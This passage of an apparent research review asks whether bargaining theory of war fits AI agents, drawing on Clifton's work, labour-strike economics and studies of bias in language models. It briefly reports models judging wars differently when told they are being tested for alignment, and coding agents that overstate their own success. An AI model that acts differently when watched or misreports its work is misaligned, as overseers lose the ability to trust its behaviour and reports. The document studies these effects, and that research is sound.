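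That version of the third premise seems plausible, and researchers can check it by measuring how consistent models' choices are. It gives the least support in the case that worries people most, a rare, high-stakes confrontation unlike anything in training. In his 2020 research agenda, Clifton also applied his caution about messy decision rules to systems that involve humans in their decisions. An agent that needs a manager's approval for each concession could behave inconsistently even if the model inside it does not.

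### What would expected-utility maximisers fight about?

Even if the strongest coherence arguments succeed and advanced agents maximise expected utility, they could still end up in costly conflict. Clifton explores how in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), part of the Center on Long-Term Risk's series. Two of his main answers, private information and commitment problems, are Fearon's. He adds miscoordination, in which the parties miss an available peaceful equilibrium because they guess wrongly about each other's strategies.

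The game of Chicken shows how this happens. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the version in Clifton's 2020 agenda, both score 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver scores −1 and the other scores 1. If neither swerves, each scores −10. Suppose each driver thinks there is a 95% chance the other will swerve. Going straight is then worth 0.45 on average and swerving −0.05, so both go straight and crash, even though each maximised expected utility given their beliefs. The same can happen when two negotiators each bind themselves to a tough demand because they expect the other to be more flexible.

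Clifton believes that his full list is exhaustive except for a few implausible cases, and he supports this with an informal argument in stages:

- Suppose first that there are no secrets. If the parties can make binding conditional promises and can draw lots together, a known result guarantees an equilibrium without waste. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, either they cannot make such promises, or the prize is indivisible and they cannot draw lots for it.
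- If there are secrets, they can also make every equilibrium wasteful, provided that the parties cannot or will not disclose them.
- If a good equilibrium exists, the parties may still settle into a bad one. Two hunters who could catch a stag together may each hunt hares because each expects the other to do so.
- Finally, the parties may not be in equilibrium at all. Either they miscoordinate, or one of them refuses to cooperate because it fears that the other punishes cooperators. Clifton considers the latter implausible.

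The last stage matters most to whether the theory fits AI agents better. Fearon's model assumes that the parties play in equilibrium, while Clifton assumes only that each maximises expected utility given its own beliefs, which may be wrong about the other's plans. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, incompatible commitments arise in equilibrium because neither party can be sure that its attempt to bind itself will succeed, whereas in Clifton's version they arise because the parties have misjudged each other. So even if coherence arguments work, they establish only that this longer list of causes applies to AI agents, not that the agents will make the demands they would make in equilibrium.

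Clifton's list covers conflicts that harm everyone involved. He also considers agents that hardly mind conflict, because they are spiteful or would rather punish the other side forever than accept less than they want. He thinks extreme forms of these preferences are unlikely, but milder preferences that favor conflict, including a taste for risk, would shrink the bargaining range.

Training could produce such preferences if it rewards agents for doing better than their opponents. Suppose that A and B in the basic model are agents whose developers reward each for its lead over the other. War is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so it puts A ahead by 0.2 on average. B will reject any split that gives A a larger lead than that, and A will reject any split that gives it a smaller one, so the bargaining range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to the single point 0.6. Training would have made these agents better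 at maximising their reward and much more likely to fight. Clifton adds that an AI which learns its preferences from human behaviour may fail to correct for biases that make people fight more than they would endorse. The third premise would then fail for the errors it is about.

### Would a better fit mean fewer wars?

The argument does not imply that more rational agents would fight less. The 30% chance of war in the basic model came from rational play, and a more rational A would take the same gamble more reliably.

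In a June 2017 debate on an internet forum, one commenter argued that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war. The commenter reasoned that war wastes resources and happens only because the parties disagree about who would win, which means at least one of them is wrong. On this view, superintelligent agents would agree on the odds and divide the resources accordingly. If they could not agree, they could simulate the war and bind themselves to accept the result.

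The simulation can address mutual optimism even if the two sides continue to disagree about their chances. In the earlier example, A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its chance at 0.5, so no division satisfies both. If each expects the simulation to match its own estimate, A values a simulated war at 0.8 and a real one at 0.7, while B values them at 0.5 and 0.4, so both prefer the simulation.

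Another commenter, citing Fearon, replied that agents have a reason to keep secrets, because one that exaggerates its strength may get a better deal. The first commenter proposed that the other side could commit to conceding more if a check confirmed an agent's secret advantage, and the agent could then submit the advantage to the check. Others objected that an agent loses some of its advantage just by mentioning it, and that the secret might be a way to break such commitments. The commenter who cited Fearon suspected that if agents know too little to reach a bargain, they might also know too little to agree to exchange information.

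The two sides also meant different things by "rational". The first commenter would not call a way of making decisions rational if it led agents to miss predictable mutual gains, and thought sufficiently rational agents should be able to bind themselves. Peace then follows almost by definition. In the bargaining theory, a party is rational if it chooses the best action available to it, given what it knows. By that definition the objectors seem to be right, because good reasoning alone does not give an agent the ability to bind itself or prove a claim. The first commenter eventually conceded that bargaining between AIs is a very hard problem about which people know almost nothing.

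In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies a bargaining model to conflict between humanity and AI with broadly human capabilities. He is still pessimistic, arguing that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely in this case.

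## Does the theory fit better when human bargainers are experienced?

If parties that make fewer mistakes fit the theory better, experienced human bargainers should fit it better than heads of government do. Labour disputes are a good place to check. Most leaders rarely face a decision about war, but a union and a firm renegotiate every few years, usually through professionals, and courts will enforce the contract they sign. They still have strikes and, occasionally, lockouts, in which the employer keeps workers out. Economists can test their explanations of these stoppages on thousands of negotiations.

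### The Hicks paradox

In a strike, the firm loses output and the workers lose wages, so both would be better off agreeing at the start to the terms they will eventually reach. Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007) quotes the economist John Kennan, who argues that if a theory could predict when a strike would happen and how it would end, the union and the firm could agree to that outcome immediately and avoid the strike. Kennan named this the Hicks paradox, after the economist John Hicks, who discussed strikes in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). The paradox resembles Gartzke's argument that governments adjust their demands to allow for whatever they both know.

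Hicks thought that most strikes were "doubtless the result of faulty negotiation". *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) takes this remark as the starting point of the economic literature. Hicks also thought a union might strike occasionally to keep its threats credible, because "weapons grow rusty if unused".

If faulty negotiation is the main cause of strikes, practice should make them rarer, at least where they are expensive. Some economists developed this idea into the joint-cost theory. In this theory, unions and firms can agree in advance on procedures for handling disagreements, but writing the procedures takes time, so they do it only for the disagreements that would cost the most. Strikes still happen by mistake over other disagreements, where the expected losses were too small to justify that time.

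### How a strike can prove that a firm is poor

In the 1980s economists developed an explanation of strikes in which neither side makes a mistake. Only the firm knows how profitable it is. A firm with high profits has good reason to claim they are low, so the union ignores such claims, just as A ignored B's announcements in the basic model of war. But each day of a strike costs a more profitable firm more, because the production it loses is more valuable. A firm can therefore show that its profits are low by sitting through a strike.

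*Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992) gives a model of this that reduces to simple arithmetic. Suppose an hour of labour is worth between $0 and $40 to the firm, with every amount equally likely, and only the firm knows the amount. During a strike the firm produces nothing and the workers earn nothing. If the union knew the value, the two sides would split it equally.

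By Cramton and Tracy's formula, the union's best opening demand is $15 an hour. A firm accepts at once if labour is worth at least $30 an hour to it. Any other firm waits, then offers half of what labour is worth to it, and the union accepts. The lower the offer, the longer the firm must wait before the union will believe it. The table shows what three firms would keep per hour of labour, averaged over the whole contract, including the time lost to the strike.

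| Value of an hour's labour | Accept $15 at once | Strike for a third of the contract, then pay $10 | Strike for two-thirds of the contract, then pay $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $15.00 | $13.33 | $8.33 |
| $20 | $5.00 | $6.67 | $5.00 |
| $10 | −$5.00 | $0.00 | $1.67 |

The $30 firm could get its wage down to $10 by imitating the $20 firm, but it would lose more in production than it saved in wages. The $20 firm gains from the strike, but would not gain by prolonging it to get the wage down to $5. Since each firm does best by waiting exactly as long as its own value requires, the union can infer a firm's value from how long it waits. The firms that can pay most settle first, so longer strikes end in lower wages. Some economists have treated this prediction as a central test of the theory.

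In the basic model of war, the game ends when fighting starts, but here fighting reveals information and stops once it has revealed enough. Lake's claim that wars caused by private information should be short depends on the same mechanism.

Chun and colleagues question this account by asking why a poor firm doesn't simply open its books. Once the poorest firms did so, the union would be suspicious of any firm that refused. Slightly richer firms would then have to open theirs too, and so on up the scale until few secrets were left. The books may not show what a firm could afford, so some uncertainty would remain. But a union can also pool what its members see at work every day, so it may know the firm's finances fairly well.

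Versions of the theory in which the union makes a series of falling demands have another problem. If the union can lower its demand at any moment, the firm just waits for the next one, and strikes shrink to almost nothing. These versions need a reason why offers come slowly, which would be harder to find for AI agents that can exchange offers in milliseconds. Cramton and Tracy avoid the problem by letting each side choose how long to wait before replying.

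### Do longer strikes end in lower wages?

*Strikes, Wages, and Private Information* (McConnell, 1989) is the best-known evidence in favour. It found that the real wage in US contracts fell by about 3% after a 100-day strike. In an earlier working paper, McConnell described the data as about 3,000 contracts from 1970 to 1981. She measured the average real wage the parties could expect over the life of the contract, whereas previous studies had used the percentage change in money wages.

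The effect is small. Half of the strikes in Cramton and Tracy's data lasted 27 days or less, and at McConnell's rate a 27-day strike would lower the wage by less than 1%. But the theory does not require a large effect. Cramton and Tracy's model also gives a wage fall of 3% per hundred days, using values they considered plausible for the other quantities.

The result did not hold in Canada. *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* (Cramton and Tracy, 2003) reports that David Card's 1990 study of Canadian contracts found no evidence that wages fell as strikes went on. Later studies of Spanish and Canadian contracts, using ordinary regression, also found no significant relationship between strike length and wages. But these studies also rejected an assumption behind that method and behind McConnell's and Card's work, that whatever makes a strike long does not separately affect the wage. So neither the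 American result nor the Canadian one is secure.

The relationship is much stronger in older data. *Bargaining Power, Strike Duration, and Wage Outcomes* (Card and Olson, 1995) studied about 2,000 American strikes from 1881 to 1886. Most ended either in a clear union victory or with the workers returning on their old terms, and the longer a strike lasted, the less likely the union was to win. *Wage Strikes in 1880s America* tested a different private-information model, the war of attrition, on strikes of that period. In this model, each side hides its cost of continuing, and the first to give up loses the whole prize. Consistent with the model, each side lasted longer when its own costs were lower or its opponent's were higher.

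So the prediction did best in the 1880s, long before collective bargaining became routine work for professionals. If experience improved the fit, we would expect the opposite. The comparison is loose, though, because many of those strikes were over union recognition, which a union either wins or doesn't.

By 2003 Cramton and Tracy no longer regarded falling wages as a reliable test. If the workers know something the firm doesn't, such as how well they can live without their pay, the theory predicts that longer strikes end in higher wages. Wages can also rise during a strike when only the firm has private information, if its costs change as the strike goes on. For example, a firm that can sell from its stock for the first month is in a stronger position then than later.

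This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but if private information is compatible with wages that fall, stay flat or rise, then McConnell's result does little to confirm it. Researchers would first have to establish who had the private information and how each side's costs changed over time, which is the same obstacle that Gartzke and others met with wars.

In *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data*, Kennan and Wilson (1989) compared several private-information models with what studies of American and Canadian strikes had found about how often strikes happen, how long they last, how quickly they settle and what wages follow. According to Chun and colleagues, Kennan and Wilson showed in a 1993 review that models in which firms hold out to prove they can't afford higher wages produce strikes of realistic length only if the union's interest rate is implausibly high.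 Chun and colleagues think that Cramton and Tracy's version fixes much of this problem.

### Disputes without strikes

Cramton and Tracy's main change was to include the option of a holdout, in which union members without a new contract keep working on the terms of the expired one while talks continue. Under US law, the old terms normally stay in force during a holdout. Workers can still put pressure on the firm by following the old contract's rules to the letter and doing nothing extra.

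Holdouts were much more common than strikes. Of 5,002 American negotiations between 1970 and 1989, all involving at least 1,000 workers, 47% led to a holdout that ended without a strike, 10% to a strike and 0.4% to a lockout. The remaining 43% settled without a dispute. Experienced bargainers therefore failed to agree on time more often than not, but they usually avoided the losses of a work stoppage.

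In the model, a union prefers to strike when the old wage has become too low to accept during a holdout. Strikes should therefore be more common after inflation has eroded the wage in the old contract. Several studies in the United States and Canada have found that they are, which is the theory's best result with labour data. The model can also account for signs that strikes become more frequent but shorter when the economy is doing well, whereas in a model where striking is the union's only option, frequency and length rise and fall together.

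A less obvious implication is that disputes costing little per day should last about as long as those costing a lot. If a strike costs a hundred times as much per day as a holdout, the wage also falls a hundred times as fast, so the firm's gain from waiting stays in the same proportion to its loss. The median holdout in the data lasted 32 days and the median strike 27.

Cramton and Tracy also adjusted the union's uncertainty to see whether the model could match the overall pattern. If the union knows the value of its labour to within 7%, the model predicts disputes in 52% of negotiations, lasting 32 days on average. The real figures were 57% and a median of 37 days. This partly answers the objection that unions know too much about their employers for secrets to matter, since a little uncertainty is enough to produce frequent disputes in the model.

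They say plainly that this is not a test of the model, and there are reasons for caution:

- In its basic form, the model implies disputes in more than half of negotiations however little the union is unsure of. The actual rate in utilities was 43%.
- Adding a small fixed cost of starting a dispute solves that problem, but a cost of about 1% of what is at stake cuts the predicted rate in half. A prediction that sensitive is hard to get wrong.
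- Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson had already found in 1969 that strikes were rarer after real wages had grown. Their model had no optimising union in it. The members start with unrealistic hopes, and the strike gradually lowers them.

A more direct test is whether strikes are more common when the union is more uncertain about profits. Tracy measured this uncertainty by the volatility of the firm's share price, assuming that investors and union negotiators are about equally unsure of the firm's future. In American negotiations from 1973 to 1977, firms with more volatile shares had more strikes and longer ones. A typical increase in volatility (one standard deviation) added about 8 days to a strike, compared with an average strike length of 50 days in the sample.

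This seems to be stronger evidence than the wage studies, because it measures something close to the proposed cause. But the finding did not hold in later American data or in Japan. Cramton and Tracy found the relationship between volatility and disputes in American data up to 1981 but not from 1982 to 1989. One suggested explanation is that unions became more afraid of losing their members' jobs to replacement workers after President Reagan fired striking air traffic controllers in 1981. In Japan, industries with more industry-specific uncertainty had fewer disputes.

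### Do professionals still deceive themselves?

The main rival explanation is self-serving bias, the tendency to believe that whatever benefits oneself is also fair. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which people played the plaintiff or defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, so any consistent difference in how the two sides saw the case came from their roles.

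Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that self-serving bias causes negotiations to fail and that reducing it leads to more settlements. They trace the bias to people giving more weight to evidence that supports their own side. Fearon classes this kind of disagreement as bounded rationality. It can arise without private information, and a biased negotiator will not notice the bias.

Babcock and Loewenstein also looked for the bias outside the laboratory, among people who negotiate teachers' pay in Pennsylvania. Negotiators there compare salaries with those in similar districts nearby. According to Scientific American, the researchers wrote to the state's school board presidents and teachers' union heads asking for a fair list of comparable districts. The board presidents consistently named towns where teachers earned little. The study also found a link between such biases and failed negotiations.

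This is useful evidence that the bias also affects people with real bargaining responsibilities, but it is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments are. Some respondents may have given the list that suited their side without believing it. A bitter history in a district might also lead to both more partisan lists and more strikes, without the lists causing the strikes.

Hiring an expert may help a bargainer, but it costs money. *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents* (Ashenfelter and Dahl, 2005) studies a system of final-offer arbitration, in which an outsider must pick one side's last offer. In the early years, expert agents may well have moderated their clients' biases. Over time nearly everyone hired one, mainly to influence the arbitrator. Each side had good reason to do this given that the other did, so both paid for experts whose efforts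 largely offset each other. Their behavior was closer to equilibrium play, but much of the spending was wasted.

### What used-car dealers leave on the table

Few studies measure how much experienced bargainers lose by failing to agree. Larsen did so in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (2014) for wholesale used-car auctions, where the parties are businesses that trade cars for a living. He estimated that 17–24% of the pairs who negotiated failed to trade even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Those missed trades would have produced 12–23% of the total gains available.

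Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy when each side knows only its own valuation. Larsen calculated that the best possible procedure would capture nearly all the gains from trade in this market. The dealers did worse, so private information alone does not explain all the gains they missed.

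The rest is not necessarily due to irrationality. A dealer who holds out for an extra $200 and sometimes loses the sale could be taking a rational gamble, as A does when it demands 0.9 in the basic model of war. Larsen estimates the size of the loss, but not how much of it comes from hard bargaining and how much from error.

How the parties negotiate does seem to matter. In this market, an employee of a third-party company relays offers by phone. *Intermediaries in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang) compared these employees across tens of thousands of negotiations and found that the best were about 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst. The best helped the parties agree faster, rather than persuading those who disagreed to keep negotiating. So even among people who bargain for a living, some failures to reach a deal look avoidable.

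### What experience can and cannot remove

Experience probably removes many errors. People who have bargained with each other before know which threats to take seriously, and an expert can warn a client who expects too much. But an experienced union still doesn't know what the firm will earn next year, and practice may even make a negotiator better at exploiting a secret. If experience reduces errors but not secrets, a larger share of the remaining disputes should have causes the theory identifies, even if there are fewer disputes in total.

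The labour evidence makes it plausible that the theory fits better when bargainers are experienced, but nobody has shown this directly. The strike studies measure how well the theory fits people who are already experienced, so researchers would need to compare novices and experts in the same kind of dispute to test whether sophistication improves the fit. The results so far suggest a moderate fit at best. The theory predicts fairly well when unions choose to strike, but it predicts poorly what happens to wages.

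Experience also does little to turn a union into a unitary actor. In Ashenfelter and Johnson's account, union leaders may know what the firm will pay and still allow a strike, because members who hope for more would accuse them of selling out if they settled. Even a skilled negotiator who sees that a strike is pointless may therefore be unable to prevent it. Chun and colleagues compare such conflicts of interest between leaders and members to Jackson and Morelli's model of biased leaders.

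We can learn only so much about war from strikes. Courts enforce labour contracts, which removes much of the commitment problem while a contract lasts. Unions and employers argue mainly over money, which they can divide in any proportion. If talks fail, they can usually keep working under last year's terms, whereas a state that fears a surprise attack may have no such safe option.

Strikes are most like wars when they could change who holds power afterwards. Chun and colleagues model a union and a firm that have no secrets from each other and must both spend money preparing for every round of bargaining. If the union loses a strike, it dissolves and that spending ends. Suppose preparations cost the two sides a combined 0.1 per round, a strike would cost them a combined 0.2, and the union has an even chance of winning. They settle if each side values the next round at half as much as the present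 one, but they fight if each values it at 90% as much, because the possible savings on future preparations then outweigh the cost of the strike.

Slantchev and Powell describe this mechanism for wars that end an expensive peace, where patience makes conflict more likely. Most strikes are different because both sides expect to bargain again when the contract expires. Strikes are therefore a poor guide to conflicts in which one side hopes never to have to bargain again.

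## Do language models share the biases blamed for human wars?

Professional negotiators seem to lose only some of their biases with practice. The argument that bargaining theory fits AI agents better assumes that they will have fewer biases than humans from the start. Researchers can test this more directly in models than in heads of government, because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times and change one detail. But most of their tests, like most of the human experiments behind Kahneman and Renshon's list, involve only small, hypothetical decisions, and many used models that are now a year or more old.

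### Overconfidence about winning

When two sides both overrate their chances, they can fail to see a bargaining range that exists, as A and B did with their beliefs of 0.8 and 0.5. The closest test with language models is Prasad and Nguyen's (2025) *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, which ran 60 three-round debates among ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each speech, each model privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3% by the final round, even though the models had read their opponents' arguments by then. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances above 75%.

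In the basic model of war, if A and B each put their own chance of winning at 83.3%, no settlement would satisfy both unless their combined costs of war were at least two-thirds of the prize. The models were much less overconfident when they debated copies of themselves and the prompt told them that their chance was exactly 50%. Their average estimate then started at 50% and rose to 57.1%. If A and B each put their chance at 57.1%, they would still have a bargaining range, because their combined costs are 0.2 of the prize.

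Prasad and Nguyen compare their models with human college debaters, who put their chances of winning at 65% on average but varied far more than the models did. On average, then, the models were roughly as overconfident as the debaters. However, neither side could settle in these debates, so the models could not draw Fey and Ramsay's inference from an opponent's willingness to fight.

Newer models are also overconfident about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents review solutions to 100 long programming tasks and estimate the chance that each was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success 73% of the time, against a true rate of 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Telling the agents to look for bugs before estimating reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage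 points. Unlike the debates, this test has objective answers, but it does not involve a rival.

### Loss aversion and framing

Loss aversion makes concessions harder for both sides. Framing also matters, because a leader who would gamble on war rather than accept terms described as a sure loss might accept the same terms described as a gain.

The most careful recent test did not find the human form of either bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, on 30 short business scenarios, five for each of six biases, and collected 12,350 answers. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the choice. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if changing that detail shifted the model's choices in the same direction as it shifts people's.

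Framing moved the models' choices by about a third of the scale (−0.34), but in the opposite direction to people's. Loss aversion scored −0.59, though results varied so much across the five scenarios that the true average could be zero. Kraishan suggests that the models may have been maximising expected value, which would look like the reverse of loss aversion on these questions.

A reversed framing effect is still a problem for the bargaining theory, which assumes that wording doesn't affect choices. A rival could exploit an agent with this bias by describing the same terms differently, just as it could exploit a person.

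Other tests have found the human pattern. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models facing geopolitical scenarios took more risks when the prompt described losses, although they chose the most escalatory option only once in more than 700 decisions. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases, including framing, and found answers consistent with bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances. Kraishan tested mostly newer models, but five scenarios per bias is a small sample for overturning these results.

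### Blaming the other side's character

A government that attributes a rival's arms purchases to aggression, and overlooks the rival's own fears, will doubt that the rival would keep any settlement. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests language models for this bias. The model reads about a controversial action, either as the person who took it or as an observer, and picks the best explanation. It shows the bias if it blames circumstances for its own actions and character for other people's. But the observer in this test is not in conflict with the person it judges. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test how a model explains a hostile move by an opponent it is bargaining with.

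The most closely related recent evidence suggests that models judge motives more charitably than people do. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked models why a doctor had reported a colleague for billing an insurer for services he never provided. One possible motive was a wish to harm the colleague, which Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 all rated lower than people did, by 0.08 to 1.71 points on a six-point scale.

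In a similar story about an insurance company, 8.5% to 16.3% of people named a hostile motive in their own words, depending on the version they read. Gemma 4 12B did so at most 1% of the time. Wu and Shi also trained simple classifiers to detect motives in Gemma's internal activity, and found no sign that the model represented a hostile motive internally but left it out of its answers.

Models may not be this charitable toward rivals. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma named a hostile motive in 55% to 93% of its answers, and parties to a serious dispute usually have some reason for ill will. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) quotes a model in a simulated nuclear crisis that attributed its rival's mixed signals to either deception or poor impulse control, and decided to assume deception. Too much charity would also depart from the theory. An agent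 that overlooks real malice may fight less often, but will also accept promises the other side intends to break.

### Discounting a rival's offer

Reactive devaluation could lead B to refuse A's offer of 0.4 and fight instead. A direct test would show a model the same offer from a rival and from a neutral mediator, and compare how often it accepts each. No such study of language models appears to exist. The test would need careful design, because the source of an offer can carry information. A rational B would consider that a rival offering 0.4 may be weaker than it looks.

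*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether models rate a statement differently depending on its stated author. DeepSeek Reasoner, o3-mini, Grok 2 and Mistral each rated 4,800 statements under ten descriptions of the author, for 192,000 ratings in total. All four models agreed less with a statement when the prompt said that its author was from China. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6 percentage points overall and 24 on politics and international relations. On those topics, it fell by under 3 points in o3-mini.

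DeepSeek's model rated one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to someone from China, reasoning that a Chinese person should hold the opposite view. Simple hostility to China seems an unlikely explanation, since DeepSeek is a Chinese company. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) interprets the difference as sensitivity to whether the opinion fits the speaker. If that is right, models might mistrust a generous offer from an enemy because it is out of character.

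In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Greco and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a real rivalry by having a model play Spanish voters and judge posts by party leaders. The same post usually got less support when it carried a rival leader's name, while the name of the voter's preferred leader rarely increased support. The model imitated partisans because the researchers prompted it to. An agent that represents one side of a dispute also has a partisan role, so it could plausibly show the same bias.

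### Throwing good money after bad

A government that has lost thousands of soldiers may reject terms it would have accepted at the start, because accepting them now would make the deaths seem pointless. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini for it in 6,500 trials adapted from a classic experiment. The model played a financial executive who chose one of two company divisions to invest in, learned how that division had done, and then split another $20 million between the two.

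People in the original experiment put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. o4-mini did the reverse, giving a failing division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the first choice and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. As an adviser, it rejected all 500 proposals to put more money into a failing division.

When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. This result is worrying for any plan to have teams of agents manage a crisis, although it comes from one model and 500 trials.

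In a further version, o4-mini put 69% of a $50 million budget into the failing division. In the prompt, the executive had championed that division for over twenty years and held stock options tied to it. Barkett and colleagues count this as escalation, but the options gave the executive a personal reason to support the division. He resembles a leader who gains from a war that his country would be better off avoiding.

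Two other tests also found little sign of sunk-cost bias in single decisions. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, and Kraishan's seven models leaned slightly away from escalating commitment, the opposite of the human tendency. The bias does appear in some longer tasks. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Qwen3 32B kept pursuing goals that were no longer worthwhile, about as persistently as people did.

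### Do stronger models have weaker biases?

Some errors shrink as models become more capable. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their own success at command-line tasks. The small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 percentage points, and the stronger GLM-5.2 by 13. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated supply contracts. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), reports that small models tend to be overconfident whatever the task, and larger ones when the task is difficult. Predicting the outcome of a war is difficult, so the overconfidence that remains in larger models may be the kind most relevant to war.

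Extra reasoning has not reliably reduced bias. In each of the four model families, Kraishan found that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were no less biased than similar models that answer immediately. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as biased after 600 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning as after none. None of the models averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario, so longer reasoning might still reduce bias.

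Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself, was the only bias that clearly ran in the same direction as in humans. It would let a negotiator gain from an outrageous opening demand. But *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) found that a reasoning model was less susceptible to anchoring in simulated price negotiations.

Deeper reasoning can also make a model more susceptible to a slanted source. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, had models forecast prices on prediction markets about who would control particular places in Ukraine. English-language material, mostly news, pushed the forecasts towards Russian capture, and when it raised a forecast, the change was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. It shifted Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecasts by 2.4 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by only 0.5.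 The two models share training data but differ in how deeply they reason. This is a single comparison and the shifts are small, but it suggests that capable agents for two governments could still start from different beliefs if they read different news, which is the problem Kirshner raised.

The most pessimistic finding is a "paradox of intelligence", which Liang and Xu attribute to a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which more capable models overthought a problem and chose worse. The models had to decide how much stock to order without knowing demand. They ordered too close to the average and chased recent sales, as people often do. Liang and Xu also cite another 2025 study, by Chen and colleagues, in which models often showed human decision biases more strongly than human managers did. In Liang and Xu's own experiment, however, the stronger models made fewer costly mistakes, so the paradox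 is not a general law. It may be specific to problems where a simple formula beats elaborate reasoning.

### Are models' choices coherent?

An agent can maximise expected utility and still hold false beliefs, so its coherence and the accuracy of its beliefs have to be tested separately. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in sequence. A model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and the researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. Before deciding whether to accept each contract, the model estimated its chance of success.

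All the models were overconfident. GPT 4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts as before and made roughly no profit, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half and did much better. Given its own estimates, every model still chose approximately as an expected-utility maximiser would have. Agents like these would satisfy one of the bargaining theory's main assumptions but still fight avoidable wars, because their estimates are too high.

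The test included models as capable as GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the weaker ones passed too, so the results don't suggest that this kind of coherence requires more capable models. The test is also fairly easy, because models only had to accept or decline in each decision. Such choices cannot reveal circular preferences or the preferential gaps that Thornley describes.

Models look less coherent when the wording changes, as in Kraishan's framing result. Another example is *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), which asked models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given facts such as the chance of success and the likely casualties. The models judged the same wars differently when the prompt also contained the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", so no fixed set of preferences over wars would produce both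 sets of answers.

Whether coherence rises with capability therefore depends on the measure. Stronger models make fewer choices that are bad by any standard, such as signing a contract that loses money. There is much weaker evidence that they are less sensitive to irrelevant wording.

### Imitation and reward

Language models could acquire a bias in two ways, which imply different trends. The first is imitation. Models learn from human writing, which contains human mistakes, and a better imitator may reproduce those mistakes more faithfully. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two fictional currencies of equal value, one of which people preferred. The models then favoured that currency in their own choices, though less when this cost them more.

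Language models also became loss-averse when their prompts included scientific papers that described loss aversion as a bias. The stronger the effect reported in the paper, the more loss-averse the model became. Because the models were copying from their prompts, this is only indirect evidence about what they absorb in training.

The second source is reward. If a bias lowers an agent's score, training should gradually remove it, as in the earlier example of the agent that refused 0.4 out of resentment. Training may overshoot, which is Kraishan's tentative explanation for the reversed biases. Reward can also create a bias. Prasad and Nguyen cite findings that models' confidence matches their accuracy fairly well before training on human ratings and less well afterwards. One possible reason is that raters prefer answers that sound sure.

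On this account, copied biases should look human and persist in more capable models, while reward should remove the biases that lower a model's score and leave or worsen the rest. The evidence fits a mixture of the two. Overconfidence in coding agents, for example, may persist because developers score whether a program works, which is easy to check, but not the agent's forecast of whether it will. Kaddour and colleagues note that some researchers have begun to reward models for accurate confidence. If this becomes standard, overconfidence could fall quickly on tasks with clear results. Overconfidence about war would be harder to correct, because wars provide few results to learn from.

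### Giving the right answer and acting on it

A model that gives the unbiased answer to a question may not act on it in a long task. The debaters who knew their chance was 50% said so at first but became more confident as they argued. Bose found a starker example in a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group gives an obviously wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt presented the exercise as a routine task, but it did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. In some of these replies, it stated the correct answer before giving the wrong one.

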